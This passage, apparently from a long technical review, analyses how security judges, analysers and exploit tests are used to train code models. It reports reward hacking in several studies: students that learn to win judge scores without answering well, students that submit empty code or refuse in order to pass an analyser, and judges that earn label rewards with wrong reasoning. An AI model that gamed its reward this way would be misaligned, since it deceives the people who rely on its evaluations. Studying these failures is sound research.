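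All three models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, which Cruz Filho and colleagues call "the honest ceiling of the current recipe". They attribute this to difficult test prompts and a fixed decision threshold, and don't claim that the teacher caused it. The students were also weak in the categories where the teacher was weak, such as harmful advice and non-violent crime. A smaller Llama Guard that supplied only about 140 of the labels was weak in the same categories, so the students may not have inherited the weakness from the teacher. Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the categories are poorly defined.

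The researchers also found two kinds of labeling error by the teacher. It often failed to flag personal information, and it marked some prompts as safe although they came from collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers corrected these labels using what they knew about how the collections had been made. In a test with one of the smallest students, the corrections changed the overall scores by no more than the noise. However, they affected only about 2% of the training data, and an overall score is a poor way to detect improvement on one kind of error.

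### Stronger students with weaker teachers

The best-known evidence that a student can surpass its teacher is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023). Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large OpenAI models on labels from much smaller ones, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The large models consistently did better than the models that labelled their data. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5 when an extra training term reinforced its own confident predictions. The usual explanation is that the large model already understands the task, and even flawed labels are enough to indicate which task it should do.

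They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student after weak supervision} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student after correct supervision} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A value of 0 means the student ends up at its teacher's level, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. The students recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is a reason for caution about using models as security judges, because of the tasks tested, that one is most like judging.

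QwQ's training on Qwen 32B-D's examples was a small weak-to-strong experiment in code security. If QwQ's 60.7% with the structured prompt is taken as its score under correct supervision, it recovered (48.2 − 48.1)/(60.7 − 48.1), or about 1% of the gap. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one pairing of models that are close in ability. But what the student imitates could explain the difference from the results of Burns and colleagues. A student trained on labels has to work out for itself why an answer is right, whereas one trained on examples also learns to copy the teacher's reasoning and code. If so, a weak teacher may harm the student less by judging its code than by writing the examples it trains on.

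### Students trained only on verdicts

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same students with different judges, using general requests rather than coding tasks. As in the earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they treated one large model's scores as correct. This "gold" judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored example answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards in GRPO, while the gold judge scored the students separately.

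Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. With the judges that scored immediately, the students' rewards rose almost to the maximum, but their gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that these students had learned to get high scores from the judges, including the gold judge, instead of answering well.

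So the rising gold scores do not show that the students surpassed their judges, or even that they improved. Using a stronger model to evaluate a student trained on a weaker model's approval is risky, especially if the weaker model learned from the stronger one. For code, a working exploit is a more independent check.

A judge's accuracy before training also predicted little about how its students would score. One immediate judge with 14 billion parameters, which received written criteria for each request, agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gold scores fell for the immediate judge's students and rose for the reasoning judge's. Comparing security judges on labelled code could be just as misleading about which one to train with.

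Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, had more success, on mathematics. Their judge, Qwen3-8B, reads a student's solution and answers whether it is correct. The reward depends on the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers, and is essentially

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

with low values set to 0. In a test on pairs of solutions to school problems, this reward was higher for the correct solution 88% of the time. The student was Galactica-125M, a very small model that solved 25.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning with four different sources of reward gave these results:

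| Source of the reward | Training questions | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| The judge's verdicts | about 385,000 | 33.1% |
| Answers a teacher wrote without reasoning | about 385,000 | 28.9% |
| Answers GPT-4 wrote with reasoning | about 385,000 | 36.0% |

Training on the judge's verdicts produced a better student than training on the correct answers, but it used about 50 times as many questions. The second and third rows compare judging with writing more fairly, because in both the teacher had to respond without working through the problem first. Its verdicts helped the student more than its answers did, though it could read the student's working before giving a verdict. Training on GPT-4's answers produced a better student than either. Shen and colleagues say that online rewards outperform GPT-4's written answers, but the judge's verdicts alone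 did not. Combining the verdicts with a second reward model raised the result to 40.7%.

An experiment in competition mathematics compared rewards from a judge with rewards based on the correct answers, using the same questions for both. A 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with a 9-billion-parameter judge scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher on three tests of 30 problems each than one trained with the correct answers. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the imperfect judge did no visible harm. The judge reads the whole solution and gives partial credit, which might make up for some of its mistakes.

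These results don't show whether the judge limits how well a student can do, because the students are so small that other limits hold them back long before the judge would. When trained on verdicts alone, one of two students also collapsed on a second set of school problems. In such collapses, the judge's rewards stayed high while accuracy fell sharply. Adding problems with known answers prevented the collapse, much as the audits did in the digit experiment of Moya and colleagues.

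### Changing only the security judge

None of these experiments changes only the security judge while keeping the coding student the same. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their students answered general requests and also learned to get high scores from the gold judge.

For code security, such an experiment would train identical copies of one student on the same prompts, with the same functional tests and number of steps. The copies would differ only in the source of their security verdicts, which would be a weak model, a strong model, or working exploits. After training, held-out exploit tests would score each student separately on each type of weakness. If a judge's blind spots limit its student, the students should differ most on the weaknesses where their judges differ, even when the judges have similar average accuracy.

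Two real models differ in many ways at once, so researchers could also create artificial judges by corrupting the exploit verdicts. One judge would pass a random fifth of the vulnerable programs. The other would pass every program with a missing ownership check until it had made the same number of false passes. Any lasting difference between the two students would then come from the pattern of the errors alone. The two real models could also write examples for further copies of the student, which would test whether a weak teacher does less damage as a judge than as a writer of examples.

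The main practical obstacle is test size. If about half of the programs are secure, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two students takes roughly 400 independent tasks per student, or fewer if both attempt the same tasks and their results are strongly correlated. The C and C++ part of CWEval, on which SRCode's student gained 10 points, has 52 tasks. The experiment would also need several training runs per judge, because two runs with the same judge can produce students with different scores.

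## Training a smaller judge on labelled vulnerabilities

Developers can rely less on a teacher model if they train a smaller judge on vulnerabilities that people have already found and fixed. The teacher may still explain what is wrong with the code, but whether the code is vulnerable is determined by a label from another source. Wu and colleagues built their system, SecCoderX, around such a judge. The judge's average F1 is slightly higher than its teacher's, but the teacher is better at telling vulnerable code from secure code on most of the test data.

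### Where the labels come from

Public databases link many known vulnerabilities to the commits (recorded code changes) that fixed them. Researchers can label the old version of every function such a commit changed as vulnerable, and all other functions as secure. This method takes little effort but is inaccurate, because a fixing commit often changes functions that had nothing to do with the vulnerability. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 92% of the labels are right in PrimeVul, 60% in DiverseVul and 48% in CrossVul.

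For their own dataset, they showed GPT-4o both versions of each changed function and a description of the vulnerability, and asked it to score from 0 to 4 how directly the function was responsible. They kept only the functions that scored 4. Together with filters for duplicates, test code and very long functions, this reduced a raw collection of 21,733 pairs to 9,387 vulnerable functions. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining functions. By majority vote, they confirmed 93 labels, rejected one and were unsure about six.

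So these labels also depend on a model. GPT-4o had a much easier task than a judge has during training, because it knew which vulnerability to look for and how the developers had fixed it. But if it didn't understand why a certain type of flaw made a function vulnerable, functions with that flaw could still drop out of the data. The manual check would not reveal this, because it covered only functions that GPT-4o had kept. It also left out the functions labelled secure, some of which may contain flaws that nobody has reported.

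### Explanations written for a known answer

R2Vul also has the teacher explain a label instead of guessing it. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote two explanations for each function, one supporting the true label and one supporting the opposite label. For the true label, it used the vulnerability's public description if there was one. Small Qwen models then learned, through preference training, to give the valid explanation a higher probability than the flawed one.

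These students became much better judges than their teacher, at least on R2Vul's own test set. The 1.5-billion-parameter student had an average F1 of 80.9 across five programming languages. The teacher reached 67.7 with the best of four prompts, about what it would have scored by flagging everything. The same small model, trained as a plain classifier on the labels without explanations, scored 72.2, so the labels alone were enough for the student to beat its teacher, and the explanations improved its score further. A teacher that is shown the correct label can write a useful explanation of a vulnerability it would have missed by itself.

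### How SecCoderX trains its judge

Wu and colleagues start with about 37,000 labelled functions in nine languages, covering 144 CWE categories. The main text lists the sources as PrimeVul and DiverseVul, but an appendix lists them as PrimeVul and CrossVul. Wu and colleagues describe their datasets as low in label noise, but by the estimates above, only PrimeVul is.

The teacher, GPT-4.1, writes an explanation for each function that summarises the code, lists the weaknesses it could plausibly contain, and checks them one at a time. The prompt includes the true label, with an instruction not to use it. Wu and colleagues don't mention removing explanations that contradict the label.

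Qwen3-8B then learns to produce the explanation and the label from the code and its CWE category. Next, it is trained with GRPO on R2Vul's training data. It judges each function ten times, and each judgement receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the explanation.

The coding tasks for the student also come from labelled vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a vulnerable function, invents several projects that might need similar code, and writes a task for each that is likely to lead a programmer to introduce the same weakness. Every task therefore has a CWE category, which is given to the judge but not to the student.

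### Comparing the judge with GPT-4.1

Wu and colleagues report an average F1 of 67.9 for their judge and 66.3 for GPT-4.1. Both models received the same prompt, including the CWE category, so access to the category doesn't explain the judge's higher score. The judge's reported average drops to 64.0 without the category, but this can't be compared with GPT-4.1's 66.3, because GPT-4.1 would probably score lower without it too.

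The 64.0 is doubtful anyway. Without the hint, the judge's scores on SVEN and R2Vul are identical to two decimal places. The recall of 77.41% matches 860 of SVEN's 1,111 vulnerable programs, but no whole number of R2Vul's 906 gives that percentage, so someone probably copied the SVEN figures into the R2Vul columns. On the other three sets, the hint raised F1 by 2 to 4 points.

F1 favours judges that flag too much code, so the next table also gives the reward gap in percentage points, calculated from the published precision and recall. The R2Vul judge had no CWE hint because Wu and colleagues ran it with its original prompt.

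| Judge | PrimeVul | SVEN | ProSec | R2Vul | Average gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0 | 31 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 57.7 |
| After GPT-4.1's explanations | 8 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 26 | 62.6 |
| After GRPO (final judge) | 1 | 23 | 21 | 45 | 22 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 32 | 25 | 27 | 24 | 66.3 |
| R2Vul's 7-billion-parameter judge | −1 | 4 | 6 | 55 | 16 | 66.7 |

The judge's average F1 rose with each stage of training, but its average gap ended where it started. Learning from GPT-4.1's explanations widened the gap on all four sets. GRPO then widened it a lot on R2Vul, which had supplied the labels for that stage, and narrowed it on the other three. Recall rose on every set during GRPO, but outside R2Vul the false-alarm rate rose more, so the results only partly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO helped the judge generalise to unseen code. Part of the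 narrowing may come from a change of threshold, since a judge that flags nearly everything has a small gap even if it could rank programs well.

The most striking contrast is between R2Vul, where the final judge has a precision of 72.7% and a recall of 71.0%, and PrimeVul, where the figures are 50.3% and 80.7%. On PrimeVul, it flagged 351 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 347 of the 435 patched ones. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain this, because PrimeVul also supplied some of the training examples. The datasets also differ in their secure functions. PrimeVul pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions, but Weyssow and colleagues deliberately included unrelated secure functions in R2Vul, so a judge can do fairly well there by recognising code that performs risky operations. A judge that relied on this would flag both functions in a PrimeVul pair.

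The judge that Weyssow and colleagues trained has the same problem more severely, with a gap of 55 points on its own test set and almost none elsewhere. Training on labels can make a judge better than its teacher on code that resembles the labelled data, but these results show little sign that the advantage carries over to other code.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In one example from the SecCoderX paper, the trained judge's verdict matches the label but its explanation of the flaw is wrong. The code, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, adds up values in numbered batches, and its label is CWE-787, a write outside the bounds of a buffer. The untrained Qwen3-8B classifies it as safe. The trained judge classifies it as vulnerable, and Wu and colleagues write that it correctly identifies the vulnerable location. But its explanation is that the code writes to the buffer before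 checking the batch number, when the printed code checks first. The check rejects only batch numbers that are too large, so a negative number would get through, but the explanation leaves this out. The same explanation would also make a patched version count as vulnerable.

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) studied this problem in judges for C and C++ code. They found that rewarding only the correct label leads to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task properly. Rewarding the judge for identifying the root cause of the vulnerability worked better. This requires a teacher model again, but only to compare the judge's explanation with the recorded facts about the flaw. Training on vulnerable functions together with their patched versions also helped the judges learn the small differences between them.

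The study also compared two ways of getting explanations from a teacher. A teacher that sees the label and the patch can explain nearly every vulnerability, but it sometimes invents facts to justify the answer, and the judge learns these too. The judge learns better when the teacher works without the label and patch and only its correct explanations are kept. But many subtle vulnerabilities then drop out of the training data because the teacher never explains them correctly, so the judge can end up missing the same vulnerabilities as the teacher even when every label is right.

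*Graph Is the Verifier* and *VulnLLM-R*, two other systems for training judges, give the teacher help that the student doesn't see. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 investigates code with search tools and a partial hint about the answer. A filter rejects an investigation if its verdict is wrong or its evidence is too far from the patched function. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) uses two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and asks them again with extra guidance after a first round of filtering. A second teacher may explain some vulnerabilities that the first misses.

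Labels can also apply to individual steps of a program. *SecCodePRM* (2026) describes a judge trained on such labels, which came from static analysers and expert annotations. The judge scores a program step by step, even while it is unfinished, so it could indicate where the program goes wrong, which a single verdict on the whole program can't do.

### The reward for the student

Empty code always passes a security judge, as Yao and colleagues found. To prevent this trick without unit tests, SecCoderX compares each rollout with a reference program, which the student wrote for the same task before training. The full reward is

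$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}} \cdot r_{\text{len}} \, (1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the student puts its code in a code block. The term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge classifies the program as secure and 0 if not. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The range allows more added lines than removed ones because security fixes usually add code.

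The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program without the names of its variables. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the new program, from 0 to 1. Because it appears only in the product with $r_{\text{vul}}$, it has no effect on programs that the judge rejects. For a correctly formatted program, with $s$ for $r_{\text{ast}}$, the formula gives these totals:

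| Length compared with the reference | Judge says secure | Judge says vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter to 50% longer | 6 + 2*s* | 2 |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 1.5 − *s* | 0.5 |
| Anything else | −3 − 4*s* | −1 |

Within the normal range, a secure verdict adds at least 4 points, and keeping the old structure adds up to 2 more. An empty program gets −3, so the model no longer benefits from submitting one.

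However, the formula can give a program a lower score when the judge calls it secure. Suppose the reference for an invoice handler has ten lines, and the student keeps all of them but adds six to check ownership and handle errors. The program is now 60% longer, and *s* is 1. It gets −7 if the judge correctly calls it secure, but −1 if the judge calls it vulnerable. When the length term is negative, the multiplication turns both the secure verdict and the preserved structure into penalties. The student therefore learns to prefer short fixes, even where a safe version needs more code.

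### Results and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested their students on CWEval and CyberSecEval. *Safety* is the share of tasks for which the student's program is secure. *Functionality* is the average score for doing what the task asked. The *effective safety rate* gives each secure program credit equal to its functionality score, and gives insecure programs none. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the averages over the two benchmarks are:

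| Training | Safety | Functionality | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Full SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without the vulnerability reward | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without the length term | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Without the syntax-tree term | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
| Without the format term | 55.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

Without the judge's reward, average safety falls by 6.0 points, almost to its level before training, so the judge accounts for nearly all of the gain. Two earlier training methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, cut the same model's effective safety rate to about 20% because far fewer of the programs it wrote worked. SecCoderX also raised average safety for its other two students, by 5.0 points for CodeLlama-7B and 7.8 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

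The gains are less certain on CWEval, which has 119 tasks, judging by the scores. The 7-billion-parameter student wrote secure programs for 40 tasks before training, 46 after full training, and 43 when trained without the judge's reward. The fully trained student's effective safety rate rose by only 1.4 points, and CodeLlama's fell by 0.9. Most of the improvement is on CyberSecEval, which detects insecure patterns with fixed rules and has no functional tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded functionality instead, and a manual check covered 50 programs.

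The trained student writes safer code than GPT-4.1 on CyberSecEval (69.4% against 61.3%) but scores far lower on CWEval (38.7% against 57.1%). One explanation is that it learned to avoid code that looks dangerous. In the paper's example from CyberSecEval, the task is to append a slash to a string unless the string exceeds a size limit. The untrained student allocates enough memory and copies the string with `strcpy`, a C function known for overflows because it doesn't check the size of the destination. Wu and colleagues explain that this could overflow if the string grew between the two steps. That would require another part of the program to change it in between. The trained student measures the string once and copies exactly that many characters, which is a small improvement. Both versions also reject a string whose length exactly equals the limit, although the task allows it. A reward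 for staying close to the old program gives the student no incentive to correct such mistakes.

### How an imprecise judge can still help

The judge improved its students even though it can't distinguish vulnerable functions from their patches, probably because the students' programs are more like ProSec's than PrimeVul's. If half of the programs are vulnerable, a program that passes is secure about 75% of the time at the judge's ProSec error rates. At its PrimeVul error rates, a program that passes is secure 51% of the time, barely more often than a program picked at random.

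The judge's errors are mostly false alarms, which do less harm than false passes while the student still writes mostly insecure code. With 24,000 tasks, ten rollouts per task and five epochs, the judge also produces as many as 1.2 million verdicts, enough to average out a good deal of random error.

The length term may matter for the same reason. Without it, most of the safety gain disappears. Wu and colleagues suggest that the student then has too many kinds of program to explore. Alternatively, programs far from the reference may give the student more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes. A rule that keeps the student close to code it already wrote would limit both problems.

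### What limits the student now

Most training rewards in SecCoderX depend on whether the judge recognises the weakness assigned to the task. Version B of the invoice handler may therefore pass on a task meant to induce SQL injection. The judge's prompt also covers other vulnerabilities, so the judge could still flag it. But the judge's training data labels only recorded flaws, and a function counts as secure once developers have fixed the recorded one. If the judge flags a different, real flaw in such a function during its own training, it gets no reward. Wu and colleagues don't measure how often the judge catches a weakness that isn't named in the prompt.

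Other tasks can make up for this. If some of them target missing ownership checks, the student can learn to add those checks and do so in handlers generally. But the tasks cover only 24 categories, while the judge's training data covers many more, so the student gets no deliberate practice on the rest.

The assigned weakness can also fit the task badly. In one published example, the original function has a flaw called link following (CWE-59), in which a program opens a file through a link that an attacker has planted. One of the tasks derived from it asks for a function that returns the plugin folders that exist. This function opens no files, so link following can do little harm in it, and a judge that checks for it will produce mostly noise.

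More training can't overcome errors in the labels, because GRPO rewards the judge for agreeing with a label even when the label is wrong. If the labels consistently miss a type of flaw, the judge learns to miss it too, and the student may then do the same. Some labels are also correct only when the surrounding code is taken into account. Li and colleagues therefore added the called functions, type definitions and global variables to each example, but the programs that SecCoderX's student writes often have no surrounding code to add.

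## Static analysers and working exploits as the judge

A static analyser or an exploit test can judge a program's security instead of a language model. A static analyser applies fixed rules to the code without running it, while an exploit test runs the program and attacks it. Neither inherits a teacher's mistakes. But a fixed rule's errors are systematic, so a rule that misses a type of vulnerability will miss it in every rollout.

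### Matching patterns and following data

Bandit, a free analyser for Python, parses a program into a syntax tree and runs many small checks on it. Each check looks for one risky construct, such as a call to `eval`, which executes a string as code. Semgrep works similarly, with rules that resemble the source code they match. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two tools with CodeQL, which stores the program in a database and traces how data moves through it, including between functions.

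A pattern rule for SQL injection might flag an SQL command joined to a variable with a plus sign. It would flag Version A of the invoice handler but not Version B or C. It would also flag a harmless program that joins a command to a table name from its own settings, because the rule doesn't check whether an outsider controls the variable.

Tracing the data avoids that false alarm. The analysis looks for a path from a *source*, where untrusted data enters the program, to a *sink*, where the data can do damage, with no step that makes the data safe. In Version A, the invoice number (the source) reaches `db.execute` (the sink) through the variable `sql`. Versions B and C also pass the number to `db.execute`, but as a separate argument, which the analysis treats as safe.

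The result depends on what the analyser counts as a source of untrusted input. The handler receives `number` as an ordinary function argument, and nothing in the code shown indicates that it comes from a stranger's browser. An analyser that recognises only the usual web inputs could therefore judge Version A safe. One that treats every argument as untrusted would flag Version A but raise more false alarms elsewhere. This problem is likely to be common in training, where a student often writes a single function with no application around it.

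Neither method catches Version B, because it contains no suspicious construct and its placeholder prevents injection. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect. A rule could require an owner condition in every query, but it would wrongly flag queries to a public product catalogue.

### REAL's combined reward

Yao and colleagues call their system REAL. They found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on their tasks and built their own analyser, which also traces data from sources to sinks. They designed it to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible, whereas other tools put more weight on avoiding false alarms. It decides by rules of thumb whether a program has made its data safe. The reward for a program that runs is

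$$r = \alpha \, q + (1-\alpha) \, f$$

where $q$ is the analyser's verdict, 1 or 0, and $f$ is the share of unit tests passed. They don't state the weight $\alpha$, but their overview describes the two parts as averaged, which would make it 0.5.

They tested the system on SecCodePLT+, which has 164 test tasks covering many weaknesses, and on SafeSQL, which has 85 tasks about database queries. The table gives the results, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. "Clean" means the analyser found nothing.

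| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Supervised, on secure solutions | 86.6 | 51.2 | 46.3 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 72.9 |
| Reward from unit tests only | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Reward from the analyser only | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Both rewards (REAL) | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

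The third row is a good argument for having a security judge. Before training, 75 of the student's 85 SafeSQL programs were clean, but after training on unit tests alone, only 5 were. The tests rewarded correct query results regardless of how the student built the query, and the student apparently settled on an unsafe method. Adding the analyser's verdict reversed this with almost no loss of functional correctness.

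The "clean" column is less informative about security, because the same analyser supplied the reward and the score. A student that had learned only to avoid triggering the analyser's rules would look the same in this column as one that had learned to write secure queries. The columns for working code don't have this problem.

A score of 100% on SafeSQL also means that the student had little left to learn from the analyser. Yao and colleagues observe that the security reward levelled off before the functional one. In their example, the student first joins user input into the query, then learns to use placeholders, and finally converts a price to a number as well. The placeholders alone prevent injection, but Yao and colleagues present the conversion as further evidence of the method's success.

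### Which judge rewards what in PurpCode

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, use an analyser alongside several other judges. They built their system for a contest run by Amazon, in which university teams attacked coding assistants that other teams had trained. Such an assistant has to write secure code, refuse to help with cyberattacks, and still answer harmless questions about security. Each kind of prompt therefore has its own check:

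| Prompt | What decides the reward |
|---|---|
| Coding task likely to produce a vulnerability | Amazon's CodeGuru analyser |
| Ordinary coding task | Tests that run the program |
| Request for help with an attack | A language model that detects harmful help |
| Basic question about security | A language model that detects needless refusals |

The student first learns security rules from examples of reasoning that led to verified answers. It then trains with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts. CodeGuru is slow to start, so Liu and colleagues pack many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single project. This lets them check thousands of programs in under a minute.

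Their student also learned to write no code, which always passes the analyser. So they gave 1 point for code that CodeGuru passes, 0.8 for a refusal, and 0 for code that it flags. With these rewards, refusing scores higher on average when the student's code would pass less than 80% of the time. The student doesn't seem to have refused harmless requests to score higher, since its result on a test that counts only answers with secure code rose from 84.7% to 97.3% during reinforcement learning.

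The next table shows how a 14-billion-parameter student's security scores changed, in percent.

| Benchmark | What decides the score | Before training | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Prompts from the contest's attackers | CodeGuru | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Running the code, and CodeQL | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

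Reinforcement learning added 44 points on CodeLMSec. That benchmark uses a different analyser from CodeGuru, which supplied the reward, so the student learned more than CodeGuru's quirks. But reinforcement learning added nothing on CWEval, where a program must both work and withstand security tests. Judging by the scores, this part of CWEval has only 25 tasks, so a modest improvement could easily fail to show. Still, a security gain as large as the CodeLMSec result implies should have raised the CWEval score somewhat, especially since the student's general coding scores held steady. The reward may be part of the reason it didn't. On tasks likely to produce a vulnerability, a program earns full marks if it contains code and CodeGuru finds nothing, whether or not it does what the user asked.

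Comparisons between models show the same disagreement. Of the six models compared, the 32-billion-parameter version of PurpCode scored highest on CodeLMSec (94.8%) and lowest on CWEval (48.0%), while DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest on CodeLMSec (57.8%) and highest on CWEval (84.0%). Liu and colleagues attribute PurpCode's CWEval score to weaker general coding ability, which is plausible for a smaller model. A model trained with SafeCoder, an earlier method, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but 20.0% on CWEval. Much of its apparent security came from refusing requests, and in one test it answered only 26.3% of the harmless ones.

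CodeGuru also determined which weaknesses the student practised on, because Liu and colleagues derived the coding tasks only from programs that it confirmed as vulnerable. They kept 24% of about 8,000 samples from a database of known vulnerabilities, and 13% of the programs that they had DeepSeek-R1 write to break particular security rules. Some of the rejected samples were probably harmless when taken out of context, but others must have contained flaws that the analyser couldn't detect. Weaknesses that it can't detect are therefore missing from the student's exercises as well as from its reward.

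### A security reward that never changed

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. The reward was weighted 60% for function and 40% for security, with the static analyser Bandit as the security judge. In a pilot evaluation on 20 prompts, Bandit flagged nothing in the programs from any of the four versions of the model, so every program got the full 0.4 for security.

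This system uses PPO, whose value model learns to predict a constant reward, so the constant has no effect on the advantages. If training resembled the evaluation, the student learned nothing from Bandit, but Bandit made the average reward look better. The four versions scored between 0.40 and 0.41, so nearly all of their reward came from the security term.

Bandit may have been right, because a program that reads a few numbers and prints another has little opportunity to be insecure. A security reward needs tasks on which the student sometimes writes insecure code. But many of these programs weren't valid Python, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that an analyser reports nothing on code that it can't parse. One version wrote valid code only 15% of the time and still counted as 100% secure. In Sijwali and Saha's earlier comparison of three untrained models, the one with the fewest valid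 programs (20.2%) had the highest share of programs without findings (99.7%), and the one with the most valid programs (83.4%) had the lowest (96.3%).

Other researchers avoid this by removing broken programs before they calculate a security score. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards programs that don't compile, along with exact duplicates, and runs CodeQL on the rest. In training, a penalty for code that doesn't run, like the one in REAL, serves the same purpose.

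PurpCode partly addresses the problem of rewards that don't vary. When few prompts in a batch produce mixed rewards, it puts more prompts in the next batch. This helps if the student's programs earn different rewards on some prompts, but it can't help with a weakness that the analyser never flags, because that weakness won't affect the reward on any prompt.

### How much insecure code analysers catch

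Lunghi and colleagues measured the errors of Semgrep and Bandit on working programs that three language models wrote for three sets of Python tasks. SecEvalPlus checks security with tests for each task, BaxBench by attacking a running server, and RiskyPy by using another model, GPT-5.1. RiskyPy contains only tasks for which one of the two analysers had already flagged a model's solution.

The table shows how many insecure and secure programs at least one analyser flagged. The counts follow from the percentages that Lunghi and colleagues publish. They ran DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model three times on each task, so those rows include repeated attempts. The table leaves out the smaller Qwen model on BaxBench because only 12 of its programs worked.

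| Tasks | Model that wrote the code | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | −0.02 |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2%) | 0.02 |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 12 of 227 (5.3%) | 3 of 53 (6%) | 0.00 |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (36%) | −0.03 |
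| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 41 (41.5%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 0.11 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 0.10 |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86%) | 0.08 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 85 of 105 (81.0%) | 54 of 76 (71%) | 0.10 |

On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only about one in twenty of them. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged most of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones. The reward gap never exceeded 0.11, as low as GPT-4.1's gap on PrimeVul's patched functions.

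The RiskyPy figures are the least certain, because it is hard to tell which of those programs are secure. Two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of them agreed on only 33. GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 74% and with the other on 72%. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real flaws. SecEvalPlus avoids this problem because it counts a program as insecure only if the program fails a test.

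An analyser can be right about most of the programs it flags and still miss almost all the insecure ones. On SecEvalPlus, 26 of the 33 flagged programs were insecure, out of 531 insecure programs in total. Because 73% of all the programs were insecure, 33 chosen at random would have included about 24 insecure ones.

CodeQL's verdicts can also be much better when the tasks match its rules. Sun and colleagues, for example, use an existing set of prompts that each target one of nine known weaknesses, and then run CodeQL queries for specific weaknesses. CodeQL only has to check a short program for a specific weakness, so a manual check of its verdicts might find few mistakes. That wouldn't conflict with the SecEvalPlus result, because many of the SecEvalPlus weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code, and a manual check on matched tasks would never include them.

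Lunghi and colleagues didn't test CodeQL because it was too slow for their purpose, and they acknowledge that more precise tracing of data could change the results. Evidence for CodeQL from other studies is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on CyberNative's synthetic programs, it did no better than guessing. REAL's own analyser may well have a larger gap on REAL's tasks, because Yao and colleagues built it for exactly the weaknesses those tasks contain, but they don't report its error rates.

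### Models that follow a wrong alert

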